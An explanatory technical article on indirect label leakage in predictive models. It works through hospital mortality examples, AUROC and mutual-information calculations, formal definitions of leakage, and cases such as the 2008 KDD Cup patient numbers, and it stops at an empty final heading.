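# Indirect label leakage: features that carry the true label in disguise, and how to detect them

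## Features, labels and why a held-out test misses this error

Indirect label leakage is an error in which some of a predictive model's inputs carry, in altered form, the answer the model is supposed to predict. Someone computed those inputs from the answer, or recorded them after learning or suspecting it. Such a model can score very well in a test and be of little use afterwards. The error is a form of data leakage, which *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, defines as the introduction of information about the answer that the model should not legitimately have.

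### A table of patients

Suppose a hospital keeps a table with one row per patient stay. The hospital wants a model that estimates, one hour after admission, how likely a patient is to die before discharge.

| Patient | Age | Blood oxygen on arrival | Palliative-care billing code | Died during the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 88% | yes | yes |
| B | 67 | 95% | no | no |
| C | 74 | 91% | no | yes |
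| D | 59 | 97% | no | no |

The last column is the label, the true answer for each row (many sources call it the target). The other columns, apart from the patient's name, are features, the values the model uses to make its prediction. The prediction time is one hour after admission, and the model may use only values available by then. These include age and blood oxygen but not the billing code, which hospital staff finalize after the patient has left.

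In supervised learning, a program uses rows with known labels, called the training set, to adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as they can. The result here is a formula that turns a patient's features into a score, with higher scores for patients at greater risk.

A common measure of such scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a random patient who died has a higher score than a random patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients who died have scores of 0.70 and 0.30, and three survivors have 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, missing only 0.30 against 0.40, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

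### What the held-out test estimates

A model can do well on its training rows by memorizing them. Developers therefore set some rows aside before training, the test set, and score the model on those. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write the quantity of interest as

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

X stands for a patient's features, Y for the label, f for the model and L for the penalty for a wrong answer. E is the average over the patients the model will be used on. Nobody can compute that average in advance, so the test uses the average penalty over the held-out rows instead. Baygin and colleagues point out that this substitution is fair only if those rows reasonably represent the cases in use.

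A leaking column breaks this condition. Suppose, for example, that the table has 10,000 stays, 200 of which ended in death, and that the palliative-care code appears for 120 of the patients who died and 245 of the 9,800 who survived. The hospital holds out a fifth of the table. For simplicity, assume the proportions there are exactly the same, so the held-out set has 40 deaths (24 with the code) and 1,960 survivors (49 with the code).

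Suppose a model uses only this column and gives coded patients the higher score. The test set contains 40 × 1,960 = 78,400 pairs of a death and a survivor. In 45,864 of them, only the patient who died has the code, so the model ranks the pair correctly. Another 31,752 are ties, which each count as half a correct pair. The AUROC is therefore 0.79, the same as on the training rows, so the test seems to confirm what the model learned.

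When the hospital uses the model one hour after admission, nobody has entered a billing code yet. The column is "no" for every patient, so all the scores are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. The risk estimates are also too low. In the finished table, 0.8% of patients without the code died, so the model now assigns a 0.8% risk to every patient in a group in which 2% will die.

The split correctly keeps the test rows out of training, but both parts come from the same finished table, in which the column already has its final value. A larger test set would estimate the 0.79 more precisely but would not bring it closer to 0.5. Cross-validation, which divides the table into several parts, or folds, and uses each in turn as the test set, has the same limitation.

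A model can fail even if the leaking column is still filled in when the model is used. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a dataset that draws mostly positive cases and mostly negative cases from separate sources, then numbers the patients source by source. A model trained on such data can learn that low numbers mean disease. New patients also have numbers, but those numbers no longer indicate disease.

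### Careful splits that did not help

In *bioLeak*, a paper on a software package for finding leakage, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and features that were mostly noise. Five-fold cross-validation that kept all of a patient's measurements on the same side of every split gave an average AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, as it should have been. Korkmaz then added one column, the share of each patient's own measurements that had the positive label, and the AUROC rose to 0.92 with the same grouping of patients.

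That column was artificial. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, set out to show the same effect in real records, using 422,534 admissions from a public hospital database. Their task was the one in the running example, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. They split the admissions by date and excluded from the test set anyone who also appeared in the training set. The models received only diagnostic billing codes. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the features, reached an AUROC of 0.976 on the held-out admissions. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the codes most strongly associated with death. The split is hard to fault, but the score is useless as a measure of how well the model would forecast death, because staff finalize the codes only after discharge.

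A model with this kind of leakage can perform well even on a new cohort from a later year. In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) built a model on the 2013 health records of 823,627 people in Maine and tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people. The AUROC was 0.917 on the first group and 0.870 on the second. In a published comment, *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) noted that five of the six most important features were common drugs for high blood pressure. The model may have been finding people who already had the condition but whose records lacked the diagnosis.

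Unlike the billing codes, prescriptions are on file at prediction time, so the column stays full and the model might keep its high score for years. But it would only tell a doctor that a patient on blood-pressure medicine probably has high blood pressure, which the doctor could already tell from the prescription. No test on later records from the same system could expose this problem, since those records contain the same prescriptions.

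Retraining a model without a suspect column gives an estimate of how much its score depends on that column. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care and had mechanical ventilation among its features. Ventilation usually begins after a patient enters intensive care. Without that column, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and precision, the share of flagged patients who entered intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17.

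### Test rows that slip into training

A better split does fix a different kind of leakage, in which test rows, or near copies of them, end up in the training set, so the model is trained on the answers to part of its test. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) checked the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying series of measurements, and found test series identical to training series in 17 datasets. In one of these, PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series had exact copies in the training set. After the duplicates were removed, a widely used classifier was less accurate on several of the datasets.

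Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a random 20% of the test rows, labels included, into the training set. Across eight datasets and three kinds of model, this raised the AUROC by 0.0152 on average. Random forests, which can isolate single cases, gained 0.0255, and logistic regression gained 0.0065. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran similar experiments on 2,047 datasets and found increases above 0.07 at the most extreme settings.

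When copies of the same row appear in both the training and test sets, the remedy is to delete them. When one patient contributes many rows, all of them must go on the same side of the split. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new people. After these repairs, the test score measures how well the model performs on new cases. Neither repair fixes a leaking column, because every row contains that column, whichever side of the split it is on.

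These figures do not show that leaking columns always do more damage than leaking rows. Korkmaz designed the added column to leak heavily, and Sharma left label proxies out of the benchmark, so their results don't put the two kinds of leakage on a common scale. The amount a leaking column adds to a score can range from almost nothing to nearly all of it.

### Direct and indirect label leakage

Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, divide label leakage into two forms. In direct label leakage the label itself is among the features. The hospital table would have this fault if it kept a second column, "status at discharge", with the entry "died" for exactly the patients whose label is "yes". In indirect label leakage the features hold something derived from the label, or record the effects of decisions by people who already knew it. The blood-pressure drugs are one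 of Apicella and colleagues' own examples, since doctors prescribed them to people whom they took to have the condition. (The formal definition treats such a feature as one whose value someone assigned by applying a function to the label.)

The direct form is usually easier to notice because the score is too good. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) studied dropout among engineering students, and its first models had an AUROC of 1.00 in every fold, which is implausible for educational data. An audit found two columns that amounted to the outcome, a graduation flag and the student's current enrolment status. By contrast, the hypertension model's 0.870 looks like a plausible improvement on earlier models of the same kind, which Ye and colleagues put between 0.71 and 0.81.

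### Dependence and mutual information

Screening methods for leaking features rely on statistical dependence. Two variables are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other. In the invented hospital table, 2% of all patients died, but the rate was 33% (120 of 365) among those with the palliative-care code and 0.8% among those without it. The code and the label are therefore dependent. They would be independent if all three percentages were equal.

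Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If 2% of patients die, the label has only about 0.14 bits of uncertainty, because "survived" is nearly always the right guess. Once the billing code is known, about 0.10 bits remain on average, so the mutual information between code and label is roughly 0.04 bits. It would be zero if the two were independent, and the full 0.14 if the code determined the label for every patient.

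Ordinary correlation measures straight-line relations and can miss others. If very low and very high blood pressure were both dangerous and the middle range safe, the correlation with death might be close to zero while the mutual information was clearly positive.

Dependence and mutual information don't indicate whether a feature was recorded before or after the outcome. Age and death are dependent, which is why age is worth including. The billing code and death are also dependent, because staff entered the code after the death. Both features would have positive mutual information with death, so whether each is legitimate to use has to be judged separately.

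Dependence from either source raises the score on a held-out test. Apicella and colleagues showed this with artificial data, to which they added one feature whose values they shifted by an amount δ according to the label. They trained a small neural network for each value of δ and repeated the experiment ten times. Held-out accuracy rose as δ grew.

A feature's AUROC can rise quickly as the gap between the two groups' averages grows. Suppose the feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the averages differ by δ. The AUROC of that feature alone is then Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. It is 0.50 for δ = 0, 0.76 for δ = 1 and 0.92 for δ = 2.

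### How many studies leakage has affected

The best-known count comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), who collected 22 reviews that found leakage, covering 17 scientific fields and 294 affected papers, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They consider this a lower bound because fields use different words for the same mistake, which makes a systematic search difficult, and because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, the running list on their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

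These totals cover every kind of leakage, including studies with no test set and studies with duplicates across the split. The list has a category for illegitimate features, which includes indirect label leakage, and 7 of its 41 reviews mention it. Those seven reviews account for 228 of the 648 papers, 156 of them from one review of legal studies. Most of the seven also report other faults, and the list does not break these down by paper. The number of papers in the tally with illegitimate features is therefore below 228, but the list does not allow a closer estimate.

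Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had public code and data. Four contained leakage, and those four were the only ones to claim that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression. In one of the four, the leakage came from features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth.

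## The formal definition: a feature assigned from the label

Data leakage had no widely shared formal definition when Apicella and colleagues proposed formulas for several kinds of it in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2025, including one for direct and one for indirect label leakage. The indirect formula captures the central case, in which someone computes a feature from the label, but as a test for leakage it is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others.

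### The two formulas

A dataset D has |D| rows and d features. In row i, the features form a list of numbers, x^(i), and the label is a single number, y^(i). The four-patient hospital table has |D| = 4 and d = 3. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", patient A has features (81, 88, 1) and label 1.

Definition 1 states that direct label leakage can happen if there are a row i and a feature f for which

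x_f^(i) ← y^(i)

Definition 2 states that indirect label leakage can happen if there are a row i, features f1 to ft and a function k for which

x_{f1,…,ft}^(i) ← k(y^(i))

The function k takes the label and returns t numbers, one for each affected feature. Suppose a clerk looks up how each stay ended and then fills in two columns, "days until follow-up appointment" and "file status". Survivors get 30 days and status 2, and patients who died get 0 days and status 7. Then t = 2, k(0) = (30, 2) and k(1) = (0, 7). The label can be worked out from either column alone, even though neither contains it. Definition 1 is the special case in which t = 1 and k returns the label unchanged.

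### Assigned and observed values

The arrow in both formulas means that someone set the value on the left using the value on the right. An equals sign would mean only that the two values match, which is far too weak a condition when combined with the phrase "there is a row". For example, a column for weekend admissions, coded 0 and 1, matches the label in some rows of almost any table. Definition 2 would be even weaker with an equals sign, because every value in every table would satisfy the equation for some function. Patient B is 67, for instance, so a function that returns 67 for every label satisfies it in patient B's row.

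Another draft of the paper uses equals signs and omits the phrase "there is a row", so its formulas read most naturally as conditions on a whole column. This reading avoids the accidental matches but also counts some legitimate features as leaks. For example, a blood test that identified a disease perfectly would equal the label in every row, but it wouldn't be a leak if doctors had the result in time.

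The arrow solves both problems, but it also means that a reviewer has to know how a column was made to apply Definition 2, and can't work that out from the values alone. For example, two hospitals could have identical columns, one filled in by a clerk who had looked up the outcomes and the other by a nurse who saw the patients on arrival. Only the clerk's column would meet the definition.

### The predicate Spurious

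Apicella and colleagues place both definitions under a broader predicate, Spurious_T(D), which is true when D contains information that correlates with the label in the training data but is not inherently relevant to the task T. Assigning the label to a feature in D makes the predicate true.

The subscript T matters because the same information can be spurious for one task and relevant for another. Apicella and colleagues give the example of image backgrounds, which are spurious when the task is to classify what is in the foreground. If the task were to name an animal's habitat, the background would be relevant. No formula defines "inherently relevant", so whoever sets the task has to decide what counts.

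### Where Definition 2 is too broad

Suppose staff enter a 1 in a column called "outcome recorded" once they know how a patient's stay ended, whatever the outcome. The column meets Definition 2, with k(0) = k(1) = 1. But every patient has the same value, so the column has zero mutual information with the label and a model can learn nothing from it.

A single affected row is also enough. The larger invented table from the previous section has 200 deaths and 9,800 survivors. Suppose a clerk marks one patient who died and leaves the column empty for everyone else. The marked patient ranks above all the survivors, and the other 199 patients who died tie with the survivors. The column's AUROC is 0.5025, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing.

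The wording "can happen" covers both cases because it means leakage is possible but not certain. The formula therefore does not separate harmless assignments from harmful ones. Separating them requires measuring how much the assigned values reveal about the label.

### Where it is too narrow

The function k has no noise term, so the same label always gives the same output. If k gives the same output for both values of a yes-or-no label, the feature contains no information about the label. If the outputs differ, a model can learn the inverse function, k⁻¹ (mentioned in the draft with equals signs), and recover the label exactly wherever the clerk applied k. A column filled in entirely by one such rule therefore can't leak the label only partially.

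Most real leaks are in between. Of the 200 patients who died in the invented table, 120 have the palliative-care code and 80 do not. No function of the label alone can produce that column, because it would have to give two outputs for the same input.

Definition 2 allows a partial leak when there are more than two possible labels. Suppose hospital stays end in four equally common ways: a return home, a move to a nursing home, a transfer to another hospital, or death. If the function k gives 0 for the first two and 1 for the others, the feature carries one of the label's two bits and raises the best possible accuracy from 25% to 50%.

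Apicella and colleagues' verbal description is broader than their formula. It includes spurious features and features that capture "effects or decisions influenced by a priori knowledge of the real label". Their two examples fit only the broader description. In the first, nobody computed the patient numbers from the diagnoses, although low numbers occurred mostly in one class. In the hypertension study, doctors chose drugs after examining patients, not by applying a function to a label that researchers constructed later. The draft with equals signs included spurious features in the definition as an alternative to k(y), but the later form of Definition 2 keeps only k(y).

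### Prediction time is missing

Neither formula specifies when the model has to make its prediction. Apicella and colleagues describe a library that wants to classify its books by genre. Its data include a column for shelf location, where codes start with "MYS-" for mystery novels and "SCI-" for science fiction. Librarians assigned the shelf from the genre, so the column meets Definition 2, and Apicella and colleagues count it as leakage. If the model is meant to suggest shelves for new books, the column will be empty and the test score meaningless. If the library has already shelved the books and only lost its genre list, the column is available and gives the right genres, even though it still meets Definition 2.

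*Model validation in machine learning* defines leakage relative to the prediction time, the population and the intended use. Under label leakage, Baygin and colleagues list the label itself, a deterministic proxy for it, and information from after the outcome. The deterministic proxy corresponds to k(y), but Definition 2 does not include information from after the outcome.

A formula can also be built around time alone. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from the logs of online learning platforms, uses

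R_i(≤t) = { r in R_i : τ(r) ≤ t }

x_i(t) = φ( R_i(≤t) )

R_i is the set of all records about student i, τ(r) is the time of record r, and t is the cutoff. The first line keeps only the records up to the cutoff. The second computes the features from those records alone, using a fixed rule φ.

The condition requires discarding records from after the prediction time before computing the feature. Suppose predictions are due after week 4 of a 12-week course, and two students each open the course page 30 times a week until one quits at the end of week 4. Their records look the same at that point, but their weekly averages over the whole course are 10 and 30. If an analyst computes these averages before discarding the later records, the feature still reveals who quit.

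This formula uses a time instead of the label in Definition 2, so the two pick out different columns. A weather reading from week 10 breaks the time rule even if it has nothing to do with the students' results. The blood-pressure prescriptions satisfy the rule even though they reflect what doctors already believed.

### Adding chance to the formula

The natural repair for the missing noise term is to give k a second input:

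z ← k(y, e)

Here z is the feature's value and e stands for everything else that affected the entry, such as a clerk's mistakes or a form that nobody filled in. Equivalently, z is drawn from a distribution P(z | y) that depends on the label. The palliative-care code now fits the definition, with a 60% chance of "yes" for patients who died and 2.5% for survivors. The constant column is also easy to recognize now, because its distribution is the same for both labels.

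Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) use a definition of this kind in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, which studies models that make predictions from several linked database tables. To test such models, they add artificial leaking columns, each made by a function g of the label. g can be exact, noisy or missing for some rows, and its output can be a number, a category or text.

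The repaired formula still needs the arrow because age also has a distribution that depends on the label, even though nobody worked out a patient's age from the outcome. The arrow also can't stand for just any cause. An infection causes a fever, so a fever is in a sense a noisy function of the infection, but a diagnostic model should use it. The definition excludes fevers only if the arrow means that someone produced the value from the recorded label, or from knowing or suspecting the answer.

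### How much a noisy copy reveals

With noise in the formula, it becomes possible to calculate how much a leaking feature gives away. Suppose half the rows have each label. A clerk copies the label into a column but makes a mistake in a random share q of the rows, where q is at most one half. The best a model can do with this column alone is to trust it, which gives an accuracy of 1 − q. The mutual information between the column and the label, in bits, is

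I = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The 1 is the uncertainty of a balanced label, and H(q) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the column. For q = 0.1, H(q) is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47, so the column carries 0.53 bits about the label.

| Column | Best accuracy | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 1.00 |
| Copy with 10% mistakes | 90% | 0.53 |
| Copy with 20% mistakes | 80% | 0.28 |
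| Copy with 30% mistakes | 70% | 0.12 |
| Copy with 50% mistakes | 50% | 0.00 |
| Exact copy, blank in a random half of the rows | 75% | 0.50 |

Upendra and colleagues included all six designs among their artificial columns. Their tasks all had two classes, so the copy with 50% mistakes carried no information about the label, even though they had computed the copy from it.

As mistakes are added to a copy of the label, information falls much faster than accuracy. Going from no mistakes to 10% lowers accuracy by ten points but removes almost half the information, because a reader no longer knows which entries to trust. A copy with 25% mistakes allows the same 75% accuracy as the half-blank column but carries only 0.19 bits. The half-blank column carries more because every filled entry is reliable and a model can tell which rows it has to guess.

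These accuracies depend on the label being balanced. In the hospital table, where 2% of patients die, always answering "survived" is right 98% of the time. A copy of the label with 10% mistakes cannot improve on that. Only 16% of the patients it marks as deaths died, because the survivors it marks wrongly outnumber the deaths it marks correctly. The column's AUROC is still 0.90, as it would be with any share of deaths. A leak can therefore leave accuracy unchanged and still make a model look excellent at ranking patients.

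Several weak leaks can add up to a strong one. Take three copies of a balanced label, each with 20% mistakes, and suppose that the mistakes occur independently. A majority vote is right if all three copies are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So three columns that each allow 80% accuracy together allow 89.6%, and five would allow 94.2%. The three columns carry 0.59 bits of information about the label, slightly more than a single copy of the label with 10% mistakes, although their accuracy is slightly lower. All three agree in just over half of the rows, and they are right in 98% of those.

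This result depends on the three columns having independent errors. If the hospital had made one faulty copy and derived all three columns from it, the columns would share the same mistakes and the accuracy would stay at 80%. Real records probably fall between these two cases, since one clerk's error often spreads to other forms.

### Values made from several labels

Definition 2 gives k the label of only one row, but in a database with several tables, a leaking value may combine the labels of many rows. For example, the hospital might keep a second table that records the share of patients who died in each ward. Joining the two tables gives each patient a feature computed partly from that patient's own outcome.

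Upendra and colleagues write such a value as

z = g( { y_k : k in A(v) } )

The value z belongs to a row v, which can be in any table, and A(v) is the set of labelled rows linked to v. For the ward column, v is a ward, A(v) is the set of its patients and g is the average. If the value is stored in a patient's own row and depends only on that patient's label, the formula reduces to g(y_i).

An average of n labels gives each one a weight of about 1/n, so it reveals less about each label as the group grows. Suppose the patients in a ward have independent, balanced labels, and a model guesses each patient's outcome from the majority in the ward. With three patients, the guess is wrong only if both of the others had the opposite outcome, so the accuracy is 75%. It is 66% with seven patients and 54% with 101. Sharma found that the increase in AUROC from this leakage shrank from 0.059 with two rows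 per group to 0.006 with fifty.

In a larger paper with the same main title, Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) measured this dilution in clinical trial data. They averaged trial outcomes by medical condition and rounded each average to a yes or no. The result matched the outcome to be predicted only about 65% of the time. That is close to the figure for seven unrelated labels, but the comparison is loose because trials of the same condition may have similar outcomes for real medical reasons.

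A feature can reveal a label even when that label has only a small weight in it. Suppose a ward has four patients, three in the training set and one in the test set, and the ward column gives a death rate of 50%. Two of the four must have died, so if the training set contains one death from that ward, the test patient also died. In principle, a model with access to the ward and the training labels could recover the fourth label exactly by subtraction. Common models are not built to do this, although a flexible one might learn something close to it.

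If A(v) excludes the patient whose outcome the model is predicting, the value does not contain that patient's label. A ward's death rate from the previous year is one example. It may still be unavailable or unsuitable, but it does not meet Definition 2.

### Measuring the effect in a simulation

Apicella and colleagues simulated a leak that their formula, k(y), does not cover. They drew one feature's values at random from a different distribution for each class, and held-out accuracy rose as they moved the class averages apart. Two rows with the same label nearly always have different values, so the formula would need the form k(y, e).

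The task had two classes. For the clean comparison (δ = 0), Apicella and colleagues drew the feature independently of the label. Their network had two layers, of 100 and 50 neurons, and they plotted its average accuracy for each δ.

Such a curve can be compared with the best accuracy possible in theory. If the two classes are equally common and follow the normal distributions from the previous section, with averages of 0 and δ, the best rule is to cut halfway, at δ/2, and assign everything above the cut to the class with the higher average. A member of that class is classified correctly unless its value is more than δ/2 below its own average, so the chance of being correct is Φ(δ/2). By symmetry, the chance is the same for the other class.

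| Gap δ | Best accuracy from the feature alone | AUROC of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |

The two measures differ because accuracy is calculated from single cases and the AUROC from pairs of cases. Measured by accuracy, a δ of 2 is equivalent to a copy of the label with 16% mistakes, and a δ of about 2.6 to a copy with 10% mistakes.

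The yardstick assumes that the leaking feature is the only useful one. If the legitimate features are also useful, the same leak adds less accuracy. Suppose the legitimate features combine into a score that, within each class, is normally distributed and independent of the leaking feature. If the class averages of this score are separated by a distance a, measured in standard deviations, the best accuracy from the score and the leaking feature together is Φ(√(a² + δ²)/2). When the legitimate features are useless (a = 0), a leak with δ = 1 raises the accuracy from 50% to 69%. When they already allow 84% (a = 2), the same leak raises it only to 87%. A small rise in accuracy can therefore come from a feature that reveals a good deal about the label on its own.

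## When may a feature carry information about the label?

Every useful feature depends on the label, alone or in combination with others, so a definition of leakage must specify which kinds of dependence count as leakage. Researchers have proposed several criteria: the purpose of the prediction, the time at which a value became known, the direction of cause and effect, and the claim that the test score is meant to support. All of them rule out the billing code in the hospital example, because staff finalize it too late. They lead to different conclusions about a patient number that predicted cancer, the library shelf code and the blood-pressure drugs.

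### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

Siemens Medical Solutions ran the 2008 KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining competition, and gave entrants data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had breast cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the patients' mammograms and described each by 117 numerical features. The data also included patient numbers. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, their report on winning the contest, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) showed that these numbers unexpectedly predicted cancer.

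| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

Ranking the patients by these four percentages alone gives an AUROC of about 0.95. This is somewhat inflated because the team chose the boundary at 4,870,000 after seeing which patients had cancer. Without that boundary, the AUROC is about 0.85. The pattern also held in the competition's test data.

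The team suspected that Siemens had pooled patients from different institutions, such as a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many, and that each had its own range of patient ID numbers. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more positive examples. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, add that privacy measures can have a similar effect, because a number generated to replace a social security number may reflect when and where someone created the record.

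Selecting patients by outcome is enough to produce such a pattern. Suppose a clinic numbers its patients in order of arrival and sees 1,000 women in an early year and 1,000 in a recent year. Each group has 10 cancers, so the numbers are unrelated to cancer. Someone then builds a dataset from all 20 women with cancer, all 990 healthy women from the recent year and only 20 healthy women from the early year. In this dataset, 33% of the women with low numbers have cancer (10 of 30), compared with 1% of those with high numbers (10 of 1,000). A model trained on it would learn to associate low numbers with cancer, even though the rate at the clinic was 1% in both years.

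The patient number helped in both competition tasks, but by different amounts. In the first task, entrants ranked the suspicious spots, and the organizers measured the share of cancer patients found at 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms per image. Adding the number range to a linear model raised this share from an average of 83% to 88% on patients the team had held out. In the second task, entrants listed as many patients as possible who were certain to be healthy, and a single patient with cancer disqualified the list. Without the number, the team's models usually included a cancer patient within about the first 200 patients. Adding the number moved the first cancer patient to around position 1,100, and the team won with a list of 1,020 patients.

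### Legitimacy depends on the purpose

Rosset and colleagues trace leakage to a mismatch between the data and the prediction task, so in their view, which data are legitimate depends on the problem. Kaufman and colleagues kept this idea and included an explicit statement of the modelling goal in their definition of leakage.

For the patient number, Rosset and colleagues ask whether patients ended up in a number range because they had cancer. If so, as seems to have happened in the competition, a model should not use the number. If the ranges instead corresponded to regions whose cancer rates really differed, a model meant for all those regions could use it, though Rosset and colleagues would still prefer a more direct measure of whatever caused the difference. Two datasets could therefore contain identical patient numbers and labels, and the patient number could be a legitimate feature in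 only one of them.

Apicella and colleagues give more weight to the model's purpose. They accept the number if the model is supposed to use context such as location, but not if the model should rely only on information about the patient, even when the regional difference is real. This stricter view suits software for reading mammograms. A hospital would want to know how well the software recognizes cancer in an image, and its staff could look up regional cancer rates without the software.

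### The no-time-machine condition

People can disagree about a model's purpose, so Rosset and colleagues also give a more precise condition for predictions about the future. The model makes its prediction ŷ = f̂(x) at time t(x), when all the features x are known. The label y is determined later, at t(x) + Δt. To avoid leakage, every training example has to follow the same order:

- the values in x_i were observed by the prediction time t(x_i);
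- no later update affected them, including the observation of y_i.

This is widely known as the no-time-machine rule. For example, it excludes a model that predicts sickness from the number of sick days if the sickness caused those absences. Rosset and colleagues write that meeting the rule guarantees there is no leakage, although this is often hard with databases that people constantly update.

A team at IBM predicted which companies would buy a product in the year after a fixed date, such as the end of 2006. The features described each company and its dealings with IBM up to that date. Adding text from the companies' websites seemed to improve the model, but only the current versions of the sites were available. Some mentioned Websphere, an IBM product, probably because the company had already bought it. The team deleted the obvious product names but could not rule out subtler traces of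 a purchase.

Sometimes avoiding leakage requires changing the prediction task. In another 2008 contest, run by the operations research society INFORMS, entrants had to identify hospital records with a diagnosis of pneumonia. The organizers had deleted the pneumonia codes, so records with no remaining diagnosis codes were more likely to be positive. Even without this clue, the records contained information that staff had added after the pneumonia began. Rosset and colleagues suggest predicting for each patient, instead of each record, whether pneumonia will appear within a fixed period after a certain date, using everything known about the patient up to that date. This requires dates for every record and diagnosis, which the contest data lacked.

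The condition also requires a prediction time that does not depend on the outcome. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead describe datasets in which the records of positive cases run from admission to the event, while those of negative cases cover the whole stay. Suppose the event always happens on day 3 and patients without it stay for eight days. If t(x_i) is the end of each patient's record, every value is known by then, but "days since admission" is 3 for every positive case and 8 for every negative one. In use, the model would run at the same point in every patient's stay, so this difference would disappear. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026), a review of models for critically ill children, treats a declared and enforced starting time and prediction gap as marks of a good study.

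The condition has a similar weakness when applied to the patient number. If a clinic issued the number at registration and never changed it, the number itself meets both parts of the condition. The error came later, when someone used the outcomes to decide which patients to include. Rosset and colleagues still count this as a violation, so they must mean the condition to cover how rows are chosen as well as the values in them.

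### Causes, effects and selection

Kaufman and colleagues also describe leakage using causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Unlike a correlation, a causal graph can show why a feature and a label are related.

Forbidding every effect of the label would rule out useful symptoms, such as a fever in the diagnosis of an infection. Allowing every cause would also fail, because some causes occur after the prediction is made. A surgical complication on the third day can cause a death, but it has not happened yet when a model runs one hour after admission. Rosset and colleagues write that causal associations are guaranteed to be legitimate, which can hold only for causes already known at prediction time. They also accept non-causal associations that are legitimately useful for prediction, so they do not judge legitimacy by causation alone.

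Lasko and colleagues draw a graph that separates a disease from the records about it:

C → Z → E

Here Z stands for the disease, C for its causes and E for its effects. Clinicians rarely record these directly. They record observations O, such as test results, images and billing codes, and the site T influences how they record them. The variables S represent decisions about what to observe and when. A model that predicts from O can therefore learn a site's practices as well as signs of the disease.

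Selection also explains the patient numbers in the clinic example. Both the year and the cancer diagnosis affected a woman's chance of entering the dataset, so the two were dependent among the selected patients, although they were independent among all the clinic's patients. The graph would have arrows from year and cancer to "included in the dataset", but none between year and cancer.

Deleting the patient number might not have removed this problem. Perlich and colleagues tested whether the 117 image features could also predict the range of a patient's number. They used only suspicious spots that were not cancerous, so that the model could not succeed by recognizing cancer. Logistic regression identified patients with numbers below 20,000 with an AUROC of 0.865, and those with numbers above 4,870,000 with an AUROC of 0.75. Differences in equipment settings could explain this. Perlich and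 colleagues concluded that all the entries, including those that ignored the number, had probably benefited to some extent.

The experiment shows that the information was available, but not how much it raised anyone's score. The groups may also have differed in age or other medically relevant ways. Still, the result makes it hard to judge whether each column is legitimate on its own, because image features that belong in a cancer model can also reveal which group a patient came from.

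### Judging a feature against a claim

Kapoor and Narayanan focus on science that uses a model's performance as evidence for a claim. Of their eight types of leakage, four involve poor separation of training and test data, three involve a test set that does not match the population in the claim, and one is the use of illegitimate features. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a guide from a software project, explains that this last type has no subtypes because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the field. Researchers therefore have to justify their features in light of what they claim.

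In the Siemens contest, a score that partly depends on patient ID numbers would be poor evidence that a program can recognize breast cancer in mammograms, whether the numbers reflect a sampling error or a real regional difference. It would still support the weaker claim that a program can rank the patients in this dataset, but few people would care about that.

The same model can support one claim and not another. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found many models that used kidney tests to classify whether patients had chronic kidney disease, which those tests help define. Such a model can automate the classification, but its high score is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

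This approach catches models that satisfy the time rule but solve an uninteresting problem. However, it works only if the claim is specific. "The model predicts hypertension" could mean that it finds people who will develop the condition or people who already have it but whose doctors have not recorded it yet. A feature that is illegitimate for the first claim may be fine for the second.

### The library shelf

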